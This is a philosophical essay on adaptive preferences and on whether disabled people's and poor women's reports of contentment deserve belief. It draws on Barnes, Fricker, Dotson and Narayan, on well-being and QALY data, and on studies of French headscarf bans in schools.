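Many disabled people say that their lives are good, and some say that they wouldn't give up their disabilities. This is a stronger claim about their own situation than the one made by women who told interviewers that wife-beating was justified, because those women weren't saying that they wanted to be beaten. Non-disabled people often find disabled people's reports hard to believe, and some explain them by saying that disabled people have adapted.

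### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) named the puzzle in *The disability paradox*. They interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as excellent or good, although most outside observers would think their daily lives undesirable. Nearly half of this group didn't rate their lives so highly. Albrecht and Devlieger wanted to explain the high ratings, not to estimate how disabled people in general feel.

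Other studies have found a wide gap between what disabled people report and what other people expect. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a survey in which 86% of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rated their quality of life average or better. Only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought theirs would be if they became quadriplegic. The fact sheet comes from Not Dead Yet, a group that campaigns against assisted suicide and had reason to pick striking findings. But *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?* (2021), a British paper, also reports that over 70% of stroke survivors called their health good or excellent, though most still had some disability.

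Disabled people who say their lives are good might be using the words differently. An eighty-year-old who rates her health seven out of ten is probably comparing herself with other eighty-year-olds. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (2021), research suggests that this can't be the main explanation. Healthy people misjudge life with a disability. When they imagine being blind, they think about not seeing and forget the meals, friends and arguments that would go on much as before. They also underestimate how much people adapt.

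Disabled people's reports of good lives are paradoxical only if disability ought to make a life bad. The bioethicist Tom Koch questioned whether there was a paradox, and suggested that social support, money, outlook and ways of coping could explain the reports.

### Barnes's argument

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks disabled people's testimony is good evidence about disability. She defended it against the charge that it merely reflects adaptation in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and again in *The Minority Body* (2016). She confines her argument to physical disabilities. A bad-difference view, as she calls it, holds that disability would tend to make people's lives worse even in a society that fully accommodated it. On her own mere-difference view, disability doesn't by itself make a life better or worse, any more than being gay does. *Precis of The Minority Body*, her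 summary of the book, adds that disability may still often or always cause some harm, but that whether it makes a particular person worse off overall depends on what else is in her life.

Barnes takes her opponents' strongest weapon to be the account of adaptive preferences she finds in Sen and Nussbaum. Her reply, as Lim, in *Review of Elizabeth Barnes' The Minority Body*, sets it out, runs roughly like this:

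1. On this account, a preference is adaptive if a person formed it because her options were limited, and it is a preference for something worse than she should otherwise want.
2. Limited options aren't enough. Men can't become pregnant, give birth or breastfeed, but nobody dismisses a man's contentment with being male for that reason.
3. So anyone who calls a disabled person's preference adaptive has to assume that being disabled is worse than not being disabled.
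4. Whether it is worse is the point in dispute, and disabled people's reports are part of the evidence about it.
5. So nobody can use the diagnosis to dismiss the reports without independent evidence that disability is bad.

Common sense is a weak basis for dismissing disabled people's reports without independent evidence. Barnes points out that most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight, and that Europeans in the 1200s probably thought it was common sense that being female was worse than being male. They could have told a contented woman or gay man that only adaptation hid how unfortunate she or he was. Barnes concludes that people who dismiss disabled speakers in this way often do them a testimonial injustice.

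Ron Amundson, a philosopher of disability, raised a similar objection against bioethicists. He used the term "the Anomaly" for the finding that disabled people rate their quality of life only slightly lower than non-disabled people do, and much higher than non-disabled people expect. One of his targets was Dan Brock, who held that a person may be as satisfied as ever and still have a worse life. According to Scully in *Quality of Life and Human Difference*, Brock thought that a good life required a wide range of opportunities and that abnormal functioning narrows the range. Amundson questioned both claims. If we assume that a good life requires normal functioning, nothing a disabled person says about her life could count against that assumption.

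Many of the reports also describe what people do rather than how satisfied they are. *Disability and Well-Being* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food. She ran a private therapy practice, owned her home, made art with her mouth and took her blender out to dinner with friends so that she could have lobster. An outsider can't attribute the therapy practice to a change in her feelings, though he may suspect that she chose the best details to report, as anyone might.

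### How much the reports can show

Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo agree with much of Barnes's *The Minority Body*, but they object in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that premise 4 "cuts both ways". If critics can't assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, Barnes can't assume that they aren't, since that would seem to presuppose that disability isn't bad. In that case, neither side may be able to use the testimony as evidence.

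That seems too strong. We usually believe what people say about how their lives are going without first requiring proof that their preferences haven't adapted. If a man says he is happy in Minnesota, we don't ask for evidence that Minnesota isn't bad for him. Barnes only needs us to give disabled people the same initial trust, and she can accept that critics may overturn it with evidence.

Marsh (2019) argues in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* that a critic who thinks disability is bad and being gay isn't will apply the diagnosis only to disabled people, so it won't trouble her that someone else could misuse it against gay people. Barnes's appeal to past mistakes about minorities may also prove too much. A hermit with no wish or capacity for relationships could cite the same mistakes to insist that his life is merely different, yet many people would still doubt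 him.

Marsh nevertheless thinks we should be more trusting of disabled people's reports, because a critic who discounts them should also doubt her own. The psychological processes that might lead disabled people to overrate their lives affect everyone. Wealth, education and life expectancy have risen greatly over the past century, but it isn't clear that people feel much happier, so non-disabled people may be poor judges of their circumstances too.

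How much a disabled person's report establishes depends on what she claims. Marsh imagines Anita, who is deaf and says she is happy and values being deaf. She is in a much better position to know this than a stranger who imagines her life as a nightmare. But if she has been deaf from birth and adds that she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never lived. A hearing person who is sure he would be less happy deaf has the same problem. Claims about disabled people in general need still more evidence, because disabled people disagree. The writer Ellen Painter Dollar, whose bones break very easily, says she doesn't hate her life but does hate her disability. In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% said they would not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

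### Three things called adaptation

An outsider who says that disabled people have adapted may mean that their feelings have moved back towards where they were before, that they have learned new skills and found new goals, or that they have lowered their standards and now call a life good that they would once have called bad. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have too readily treated adaptation like getting used to a smell, when it also involves judgement, coping and a person's surroundings.

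Suppose Tom, a footballer, loses the use of his legs. He is miserable for a year, then begins to enjoy his breakfast and his children again. If he now says he feels fine, he is telling the truth about how he feels. He also takes up wheelchair basketball and becomes good at it, so his life has improved, and his report reflects that. Neither change is a reason to disbelieve him, though someone who thinks a good life requires more than feeling good could say that his renewed enjoyment doesn't make up for everything he lost.

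Now suppose Tom's building has no lift. He has been out twice this year, but he says he gets out plenty. His answer is a poor measure of how often he can go out, because he has lowered his standard for what counts as plenty. Only a lowered standard of this kind gives us reason to discount what he says.

It can be hard to tell whether Tom has a new goal, and now prefers staying in, or has only lowered his standards. The landlord could find out by installing a lift. If Tom then goes out every day, he had learned to call his confinement acceptable while still preferring to leave it. But even if he had lowered his standards for going out, that would be no reason to doubt what he says about basketball.

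### Life satisfaction after people become disabled

In a 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims by Philip Brickman and colleagues, the 29 people with spinal cord injuries remembered their happiness before the accident as 4.41 out of 5 and rated it 2.96 about a year afterwards. This was a large fall, though the later rating was still above the midpoint of the scale and higher than the researchers had expected. Many people believe the study showed that both groups soon returned to their earlier levels of happiness, and so that nearly everyone recovers, but Hiller (2023), in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, points out that it did not find this. The study was also a poor test of recovery, because it relied on people's memories of life before the accident.

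Better evidence comes from panel surveys, which question the same people year after year and so record how satisfied they were before they became disabled. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated with Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), the psychologist Richard Lucas used such surveys to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the years that followed. A fall of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom sixth. In *Does happiness adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee used British data and estimated a larger recovery, of about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was. At that rate, someone whose satisfaction fell from 7 to 5 out of 10 would recover to between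 5.6 and 6.

Hiller concludes from the wider literature that disabled people have lower well-being on average, that the difference lasts, and that ableism (prejudice and discrimination against disabled people) probably doesn't account for all of it. Hiller has had chronic migraines for decades and attributes few of their bad effects to ableism. But Hiller finds that disabled people in wealthy countries typically lead good lives, and that the difference is smaller for some conditions people are born with. This may be because someone born deaf, for example, hasn't lost anything she was used to, or because she learned early to expect less. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

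This research counts against the claim that disability makes no difference on average, but it doesn't justify dismissing the people who say their lives are good. Suppose 90 of 100 disabled people rate their lives at 8 out of 10, as non-disabled people do, and the other 10 are in severe pain and rate theirs at 3. The average is then 7.5, but all 100 may be telling the truth.

The evidence of a lasting fall also comes from disabled people's own reports. If people adapted so completely that they would call any life good, Lucas would have found a full recovery. A critic who answers that the true loss is even larger than people say would need other evidence for the extra loss, as premise 5 requires.

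### Whose ratings should health economists use?

Health economists compare treatments by counting quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They give each condition a weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead, and multiply the weight by the number of years a person spends with the condition. One way to find the weight is the time trade-off. If someone thinks ten years with a condition would be about as good as six years in full health, the weight is 0.6. People who have the condition often give it a higher weight than members of the public who are only imagining it.

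Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.6 and patients give it 0.8. A cure that lasts ten years then produces 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs on the public's ratings, but only 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 on the patients'. A treatment that extends someone's life by ten years but leaves her with the condition produces 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs on the public's ratings and 10 × 0.8 = 8 on the patients'.

| Treatment | Public's weight (0.6) | Patients' weight (0.8) |
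|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition for ten years | 4 QALYs | 2 QALYs |
| Gives ten more years of life with the condition | 6 QALYs | 8 QALYs |

So if economists believe the patients, saving disabled people's lives looks more worthwhile, and curing or preventing disability looks less so. If they believe the public, a hospital short of ventilators has more reason to give them to patients who aren't disabled. Amundson objected to this second result in *Disability, Ideology, and Quality of Life* (2005), which criticises using disabled people's supposedly low quality of life to justify cutting their health care.

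The two groups may be answering different questions. A member of the public who imagines becoming paralysed probably thinks about the shock of the first year, whereas someone who has been paralysed for twenty years describes her life now. The first year matters when deciding whether to prevent spinal injuries, but not when deciding whether to treat pneumonia in a woman who got through that year long ago, so it seems unfair to use the public's weight against her.

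Even the weight that patients give her condition leaves her at a disadvantage, because ten more years of life count as 8 QALYs for her and 10 for someone in full health. Some critics of QALYs have proposed measures that count every year of life equally for everyone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the Covid-19 pandemic gave this idea further impetus. Such a measure would remove her disadvantage without anyone having to decide whether she has adapted. But it would give no credit to a treatment that relieves pain without prolonging life, so economists would still need ratings for other decisions.

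### Low expectations and claims for support

Some reports may reflect low expectations that come from exclusion. *Independent living, emotional well-being, and quality of life in people with disabilities* (2023) found that disabled people took part in social life infrequently, but perceived few restrictions and were reasonably satisfied. They may have been doing as much as they wanted, or, like Tom, they may have stopped counting what they couldn't do.

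If wheelchair users are satisfied with the buses because they have come to expect little of them, officials shouldn't treat that satisfaction as evidence that the buses are accessible. But low expectations of buses have little bearing on whether a wheelchair user is right to say that being unable to walk hasn't ruined her life. A critic who attributes her low expectations to exclusion has found a fault in how society treats her, and Barnes could agree.

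Another worry is that governments will spend less on disabled people if everyone believes they are doing well. Marsh accepts that this could happen, and cites Amundson on the danger. Barnes replies by comparing disability with pregnancy. Women can demand maternity leave and somewhere to breastfeed at work without saying that it is bad to be female, because they are asking society to stop penalising them for a difference. Similarly, a deaf student can ask for an interpreter without describing deafness as a tragedy.

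The comparison is less helpful for someone in constant pain, because no change in society would end the pain. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon separates conditions such as deafness and dwarfism, where she thinks people lose important opportunities only because of how society treats them, from conditions such as chronic pain, where some loss is unavoidable. She accepts that if society removed every such disadvantage for deaf people, they would no longer be entitled to a cure, and she admits that this may sound callous. But people in pain can ask for treatment without denying that their lives are good. Dollar, for example, can say that she has a good life and that her bones shouldn't break.

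### How far the analogy with poverty goes

Some of Barnes's criticisms also apply to outsiders who diagnose adaptive preferences in poor women. In both cases, outsiders may imagine a life they haven't lived, concentrate on its worst feature and treat any disagreement as a symptom of adaptation. They may also fail to ask how far their own preferences are adaptive.

But premise 4 doesn't carry over to hunger or beatings. Nobody in the debate about Jayamma or the malnourished women of Andhra Pradesh argues that low pay and malnutrition are merely different ways of living. So an official who sets aside a hungry woman's contentment isn't assuming the point in dispute. Barnes's argument applies better to Amal, who trained herself to be shy, because people do disagree about whether her shyness is bad for her.

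In her 2009 article, according to Begon, Barnes trusts preferences that arise from facts about who a person is, such as her sex or her disability, and distrusts those that arise from mistreatment, such as a kidnap victim's attachment to his captor. On this view, most disabled people's preferences are trustworthy but Jayamma's are not. Begon objects that this is the wrong distinction. Chronic pain is a fact about a person's body, but it can still deprive her of important opportunities, while much of what makes deafness disabling comes from other people. A disabled woman who has lived in an institution since childhood and says she doesn't want to leave may have more in common with Jayamma than with Panzarino.

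Disabled people's lives have also changed the standard that Nussbaum uses to judge preferences. Early versions of her list of capabilities included the use of all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people couldn't flourish. From about 2000 she revised the list to recognise how well many disabled people live, and it now refers only to being able to use the senses. She kept nourishment on the list even though malnourished women seemed content. It is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, because a deaf woman can talk with her friends in sign language, but a hungry woman can't be nourished without food.

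## When is discounting someone's account of her own preferences a testimonial injustice?

Barnes thought that people who dismiss disabled speakers' reports of good lives often do them a testimonial injustice. The term comes from Miranda Fricker's *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Her examples aren't about adaptive preferences, but she explains which kinds of disbelief wrong a speaker and which are only mistakes. That distinction helps in assessing the complaint that a diagnosis discredits the person diagnosed.

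### Fricker's conditions

Fricker thinks a hearer should believe a speaker to the degree that the evidence supports what she says. A speaker suffers the central kind of testimonial injustice when two conditions hold:

1. A hearer gives her less credibility than the evidence warrants.
2. He does so because he is prejudiced about a social group she belongs to.

Fricker is mainly interested in systematic cases, where the same prejudice also harms the speaker in other parts of her life, such as work, school and the courts. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*. An all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts him of raping a white woman, although his lawyer has shown that whoever beat her led with his left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. Fricker thinks the jurors sincerely find him guilty, because prejudice has affected their judgement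 of whom to believe.

An innocent error about someone's credibility is not a testimonial injustice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who gives little weight to an academic's opinion about ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, when he is actually an ethicist in a medical department. He gets less credibility than he deserves, but the philosopher hasn't wronged him, and Fricker thinks this would be true even if the philosopher had searched the web carelessly.

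Good intentions alone don't make an error innocent. In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects that Ripley has murdered her fiancé. Her fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, tells her that there is female intuition and then there are facts. He may mean to be kind, and may not notice that he is using her sex to silence her. But she is right, and Greenleaf misses the truth because he doesn't listen to her.

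### Can a general theory be a prejudice?

An official who has read Sen might have no contempt for poor women, yet hardly believe Jayamma when she tells him she is satisfied, because he thinks deprivation lowers people's expectations. If the evidence supported what she said, he has met Fricker's first condition. Whether he meets the second depends on why he accepts Sen's theory and how he uses it.

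Greenleaf also relied on a general theory, that women are too intuitive to be rational, so doubting someone on the basis of a general theory isn't always innocent. But the theory of adaptation applies to anyone with few options, whatever group they belong to. An official who applied it to everyone in that position, on good evidence, would at worst be making an innocent error about Jayamma. If he applies it to kiln workers but never to colleagues who have come to accept dull jobs, the theory alone doesn't explain whom he doubts, and his selectiveness is evidence that the second condition holds.

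Fricker thinks a stereotype can influence a hearer who doesn't believe it, so the official may be prejudiced even if he sincerely denies it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, she regards judging credibility as a kind of perception, and prejudice can distort how a speaker seems before the hearer has thought about it.

A belief can also begin innocently and become a prejudice. Fricker describes Solomon, who grows up in a small community where he has never met a woman who engaged in abstract thinking, and concludes that women aren't good at it. He then studies alongside women at university. If he sees how able they are and doesn't change his mind, he is prejudiced. An official could become prejudiced in the same way if he took his theory from a book in good faith and then ignored everything the kiln workers told him.

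Jenson worried that officials who class forced trade-offs as adaptive preferences may disbelieve people such as the mother who can't feed her daughter. An official might disbelieve her only because his training manual classes her preferences as adaptive. On Fricker's account, he does her a testimonial injustice only if he is prejudiced himself, but she loses just as much credibility if it was the manual's writer who was prejudiced.

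Sometimes the prejudice is about what a speaker says and not about who the speaker is. In Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Lord Henry refuses to believe that Dorian knows a woman who is a genius. His prejudice is against women, but Dorian is a man. According to an article in *American Philosophical Quarterly*, Davis, Dembroff and Whitcomb count this as an epistemic injustice too. Similarly, an official who finds it absurd that anyone could like living in purdah might dismiss a male sociologist who reported that some women do, even without any prejudice against sociologists.

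It also matters which of a speaker's claims the hearer doubts. It seems unjust to Marsh merely to fail to believe a disabled person who says she values being disabled. But he doubts that it is a testimonial injustice to question a comparison with a life the speaker has never lived, as when a man blind from birth says that his blindness makes him no worse off.

Begon observes that people who have adapted tend to accept that something is valuable but think it is good for others and not for people like them. A woman with Down's syndrome might say this about education if her school had made no effort to include her. An official can accept her view that education is valuable and believe that she is happy without it. He only has to doubt that she has had the schooling she was entitled to.

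### If she complains, and if she doesn't

Suppose an official visits a woman to find out whether her marriage is harming her. If she complains, he concludes that it is. If she says she is content, he concludes that she has adapted. If she objects to that diagnosis, he concludes that the adaptation is deep. The diagnosis is self-sealing, because nothing she could say would count in favour of her marriage.

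Tom Robinson is in a similar position. Mayella Ewell, a white woman, grabbed him and tried to kiss him. People would have called it an assault whether he pushed her away or stood still, so he ran, and the prosecutor treats his running as a sign of guilt. McCoy sets out a political version of the objection, that someone who accuses his opponents of false consciousness seems to conclude that they are deluded when they might have good reasons to disagree.

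The official's reasoning is also mistaken as a matter of probability. Write W for "her life is going well". Before she speaks, his probability for W must equal the average of what it would be after each answer, weighted by how likely he thinks each answer is:

P(W) = P(W | content) × P(content) + P(W | complains) × P(complains).

A listener can't consistently count both a woman's complaint and her contentment as evidence against her marriage. If a complaint would lower his probability that the marriage is good, a contented answer has to raise it, because the average of his probabilities after each answer, weighted by how likely he thinks that answer is, must equal his probability before he asks.

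A listener can consistently give very little weight to a contented answer, such as the kiln worker's acceptance of her wage, when nearly all workers accept their wages whether or not they are fair. This could be the right way to treat answers in a village where hardly anybody complains to officials.

Contentment can be evidence of adaptation if the official already knows from another source that the woman is badly off. The kiln's accounts would show him that Jayamma earned less than the men, whatever she said about it. Her acceptance might mean that she had adapted, or that she was afraid to object. But his reasoning is circular if her contentment is his only evidence both that her marriage harms her and that she has adapted to the harm.

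Theories of false consciousness can make testable predictions. *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness* distinguishes oppressed people who pretend to believe the ruling class's ideology from those who really believe it. Pretending helps them avoid persecution and win favour with the powerful. Real belief helps them think well of themselves and motivates them to succeed as far as their situation allows. Together, these explanations could account for almost any contented answer. But only a woman who is pretending should talk differently among friends she trusts, so a researcher who commits to one explanation before comparing her answer with what she tells those friends can find out that he was wrong.

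### What a fair discount looks like

An invented example shows how much weight a contented answer deserves. An official thinks it equally likely that Rekha's life is going well or badly. Suppose that nine in ten people whose lives are going well say so, and let q be the share of people whose lives are going badly who say the same. Rekha tells him that her life is going well. The probability that it is going well is now

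0.9 / (0.9 + q).

The table shows how the result depends on q and what he should have concluded if she had said her life was going badly.

| Share of those doing badly who say they are doing well (q) | Probability that Rekha is doing well if she says so | Probability that she is doing well if she says she isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 in 10 | 60% | 20% |
| 9 in 10 | 50% | 50% |

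If q is one in ten, the official should more or less take her word for it. If it is six in ten, he should discount her report heavily but still give it some weight. If it is nine in ten, he should give her report no weight, and on these figures a complaint would carry no weight either.

How much to discount her account is therefore an empirical question. A theory of adaptation gives the official reason to expect that some people who are doing badly will say they are doing well, but he can't work out from the theory whether q is two in ten or nine in ten. To estimate q, he has to find people who he knows on other grounds are doing badly, and see what they say. This is fairly easy for some illnesses. For example, a clinic can test women for anaemia and compare the results with what they said about their health. But there is no such test for how well a whole life is going. If he estimates q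 by counting every woman in purdah as doing badly, he assumes what he is trying to establish.

He also needs evidence about people who answered in circumstances like Rekha's. Perhaps six in ten women who are doing badly say they are doing well when their mothers-in-law are in the room, but only three in ten say so when alone with the interviewer. If Rekha gives the same answer in private, he can give it more weight, because the probability that she is doing well is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%.

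Evidence about Rekha herself could make even more difference. Begon reports that Barnes suggests looking for a clear disconnect between a person's preference and the rest of her life, including what makes her anxious or afraid. Suppose that eight in ten people who are doing well say they are and show no sign of fear, and that only two in ten people who are doing badly do the same. If Rekha says she is doing well and shows no sign of fear, the probability that she is doing well is 80%. Begon objects that women who have internalised everyday sexism may feel no such conflict, and that people can be anxious in situations they prefer on the whole. The official would therefore still make mistakes in both directions, though probably fewer than if he relied on her answer alone.

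If q is six in ten and he settles on 60%, he has matched his belief to the evidence, so by Fricker's definition he does Rekha no testimonial injustice. But Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a hearer can do a speaker testimonial injustice even when he gives her exactly the credibility she merits. For example, an official who thinks village women are simple might arrive at 60% by luck. He would have doubted Rekha just as much if q had been one in ten. It seems plausible that he wrongs her, even though he gives her the right amount of credibility.

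Crawford argues in *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* that a prejudiced hearer wrongs a speaker because he can't justify his response to her. This suggests a test, imagining how the official would explain to Rekha why he discounts her account. He could tell her that most of the women the clinic found to be anaemic had said they were well, and ask whether she would like a blood test. But he could hardly tell her that women like her don't know their own minds.

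People may even agree that their own accounts of their preferences should be discounted. Begon describes a woman who gave up her dream of being a scientist because a sexist teacher subtly undermined her. She doesn't share his view that science is not for women, so if she finds out what he did, she has a reason of her own to question whether she really prefers the career she chose.

Marsh adds an argument from moral risk. When it is very uncertain whether disabled people are right about their lives, sceptics have a reason to listen more carefully, because disbelieving them could be painful and disrespectful. Trusting a hungry woman too readily is also risky. Begon warns that if everyone took reports of satisfaction at face value, mistreatment might go unrecognised because "no one complains". Offering Rekha the blood test reduces both risks, since the official doesn't have to tell her that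 she is wrong about her health.

### When believing her is not enough

Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, which can occur even when everyone believes the speaker. In *Children and Marginalization*, Bartlett (2022) explains that people suffer this injustice when they struggle to understand or communicate part of their experience because their society has no concept for it. The concept is missing because these people are marginalised, so their experience hasn't become part of their society's shared understanding.

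Fricker's main example is sexual harassment, a concept that didn't exist before the 1970s. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell because a professor was harassing her. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had no name for what had happened, so she gave "personal reasons" for leaving. Her claim failed, as *Hermeneutical Injustice* recounts, though the people who handled it may have believed everything she wrote.

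Vasanti once had no sense that her husband was violating her rights, so she could have told a sympathetic visitor everything she thought about her marriage without mentioning rights. In another of Fricker's examples, Wendy Sanford and her husband had both blamed her for how she felt before she learned about postnatal depression at a women's group in the late 1960s. If someone had asked her a week earlier what was wrong, she might sincerely have said that the fault was hers.

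But Sanford and Wood already knew that something was wrong, and the new concept helped them describe their distress. A woman who reports no distress is a harder case. An outsider who says she would complain if she had the concept is guessing, and may make the diagnosis self-sealing again. He could offer her the concept and see whether she finds it useful, but her approval wouldn't settle the matter, because cult recruiters also give people new words for their lives, and many are grateful. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, argues that consciousness-raising can give people a justified basis for criticising their society under certain conditions, but that some practices only appear to raise consciousness.

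*Hermeneutical Injustice* argues that this kind of injustice doesn't always require a missing concept. For example, a wife may know the word "cruelty" but have learned to use it only for beatings that break bones. An outsider would then need to discuss with her what counts as cruelty, since she already has the word.

The hearer may also be the one who lacks the concept. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses marginalised groups that have produced their own ways of understanding their experience. Dominik (2025) describes a related fault called interpretive injustice, in which a hearer interprets a speaker's words using the concepts of a different social and linguistic group, despite relevant differences between the groups. If an interviewer had translated *sabr*, the patience that the Egyptian teacher Nadia practised, as "resignation",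 he would have believed her but recorded that she had given up, when she meant a religious discipline. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) advises doctors to start from the life a patient has led, which should help them make fewer such errors.

### What speakers leave out

The philosopher Kristie Dotson distinguishes two ways in which audiences silence people. In testimonial quieting, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows things. In testimonial smothering, according to an interview in The Feminist Wire, the speaker limits her own account to what her audience has shown it can understand. *'Testimonial Throttling' and Epistemic Injustice* gives Dotson's three conditions for smothering. What the speaker would say must be unsafe or risky. The audience must have shown her that it is not competent to understand it. This incompetence must come, or seem to come, from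 harmful ignorance.

Suppose a Pirzada woman values her burqa, but it makes her feel faint in hot weather. A foreign interviewer has just called the custom barbaric. If she mentions feeling faint, he may take it as a plea for rescue and use it against her community, so she says she has no complaints. He then attributes her contentment to adaptation. A woman with chronic pain might likewise keep quiet about it in front of someone who already thinks her whole life is a tragedy.

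*Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts* argues that women who have suffered domestic violence are vulnerable to smothering when they see doctors, and that this may help explain why so few mention the violence. Some will also be afraid of their husbands, and others may see no point in speaking, like the Bangladeshi woman who asked an interviewer what use her opinion was. A doctor can't infer from a patient's silence that there is no violence or that she has come to accept it.

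Smothering could itself become an unfalsifiable explanation, since a critic might say that any contented speaker was holding something back. Dotson's conditions partly guard against this because they are partly about the audience. A researcher can listen to recordings of earlier interviews to check whether the interviewers misunderstood women who complained, and see whether the same women say more to somebody else.

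Officials who distrust contented women can also make the women's answers less informative. In Rekha's case, nine in ten people who were doing well said so. Suppose women learn that officials treat any praise of a traditional marriage as a symptom, and a third of the women who would have truthfully said they were doing well stop saying so. Then only six in ten of the women who are doing well say so. If six in ten of the women who are doing badly also say they are doing well, Rekha's answer no longer raises the probability that she is doing well above 50%. An official who ignored her answer would be calculating correctly and would satisfy Fricker's rule that belief should match the evidence. But her answer would be uninformative only because his colleagues had refused to believe women like her.

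## Should policy add options or override choices?

An official who can't tell whether Rekha's life is going well can still offer her something better than she has now. Critics of diagnosis generally want governments to give women more options, such as a job or a refuge, and let them choose. A government that forbids what a woman has been choosing overrides her, often on the grounds that the choice was never really hers.

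### Narayan's case against compulsory unveiling

Narayan thinks the two kinds of policy are very different morally and politically. She opposes bans on practices such as veiling, partly because of what it takes to enforce them. A state that compels women to unveil has to watch and frighten them, just as one that compels them to veil does. She asks her readers to imagine police chasing women who wear make-up, threatening them with arrest and manhandling them while they scrub their faces.

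Narayan's central reason is that women have many different attitudes to veiling, and the state should respect them. Liberal feminists often say they respect women's choices, but only if the choices are autonomous. Narayan worries that some set the standard so high that women in other cultures will fail it. She proposes an undemanding test for deciding when the state may use force. A choice counts as autonomous if the person making it is a normal adult, with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment, and nobody is literally coercing her. She can pass this test even under heavy social pressure, and even if only one of her options is morally acceptable to her.

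Governments can still do a lot under the thin test. Narayan supports policies that protect women from people who force them to comply and that improve women's education, employment and legal rights. Police who arrest Vasanti's husband override his choices, not hers. A law that fines the kiln for underpaying Jayamma doesn't penalize her, though she could still lose her job because of it.

Passing the test only protects a woman from the police. It doesn't show that she is well off or that her preferences are undamaged. That limit seems sensible, because an official can find out whether a woman is an adult and whether someone is threatening her much more easily than how her preferences formed. Narayan also thinks bans often reduce women's actual liberty for the sake of autonomy they might have later. A woman who is forbidden to go out veiled and can't bear to go out unveiled will stay at home,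 which is unlikely to make her more independent.

But the test covers only adults, and the best-studied veil bans apply to schoolgirls.

### Headscarves in French schools

In September 1994 the French education minister, François Bayrou, issued a circular asking state schools to prohibit conspicuous religious signs, chiefly the Islamic headscarf. About 3,000 cases needed a mediator in the following school year, and 139 ended in exclusion. Most schools had adopted the ban by 2004, when parliament made it law.

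Abdelgadir and Fouka (2019), in *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, studied the 2004 law using labour force surveys from 2005 to 2012. They counted a French-born woman as Muslim if her father was born in the Maghreb (north-west Africa) or the Middle East, because the surveys don't record religion. They compared the education gap between Muslim and other women in two age groups, those who were at least 19 in 2004 and had probably left school, and those who were younger. From the older group to the younger, the share of Muslim women who hadn't finished any secondary education rose by 3.9 percentage points relative to other women. This is a large effect, since only 19.1% of the whole sample hadn't finished any.

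The girls who had worn headscarves to school were too few to account for a change of this size on their own. Abdelgadir and Fouka think the law made school more hostile for Muslim girls, including those who had never veiled. They also interviewed a woman whose school had suspended her for veiling before 2004. Her parents eventually persuaded her to take the headscarf off so she could go back, but by then she had fallen behind.

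In *Behind the Veil* (2023), Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez studied the 1994 circular and found the opposite. Using surveys from 2005 to 2019, they identified Muslim women by their father's nationality at birth and compared those who reached puberty before and after the circular, because girls usually start to veil around that age. The share of women in the Muslim group who finished high school rose by 7.2 to 7.8 percentage points relative to other women, but men in the Muslim group showed no such rise. When Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez repeated Abdelgadir and Fouka's analysis with the longer run of surveys, they found no significant effect of the 2004 law. The original result also didn't hold when they moved the dividing line between the age groups by a year.

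They explain the rise by suggesting that a "silent majority" of Muslim girls didn't want to veil but were under pressure to do so. In their model, a girl's well-being is

U = u(e) − ½c(v − v_max)² + σev

where e is the effort she puts into school, v is how closely she follows her parents' religious rules there, and v_max is the most that the school allows. Her parents penalise her for doing less than the school allows, and c measures how severely. If σ is positive, following the rules makes school easier for her, and if σ is negative, it makes school harder.

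Suppose u(e) = 10e − e² and c = 1, and a ban lowers v_max from 8 to 6. A girl with σ = 1 follows the rules as closely as she can, and the ban reduces her effort at school from 9 to 8. A girl with σ = −1 follows them less closely than the school allows. After the ban, she can drop more rules for the same penalty, so her effort rises from 2 to 4. She benefits from losing an option because her parents can no longer blame her for not taking it.

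This result depends on parents penalising a girl only for what she could have done at school and didn't. If they would rather take her out of school than let her go unveiled, the ban hurts her too. Few parents seem to have gone that far in 1994, since more than 95% of the families in the disputed cases gave way. But Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez acknowledge that their data can't show directly whether the ban relieved family pressure.

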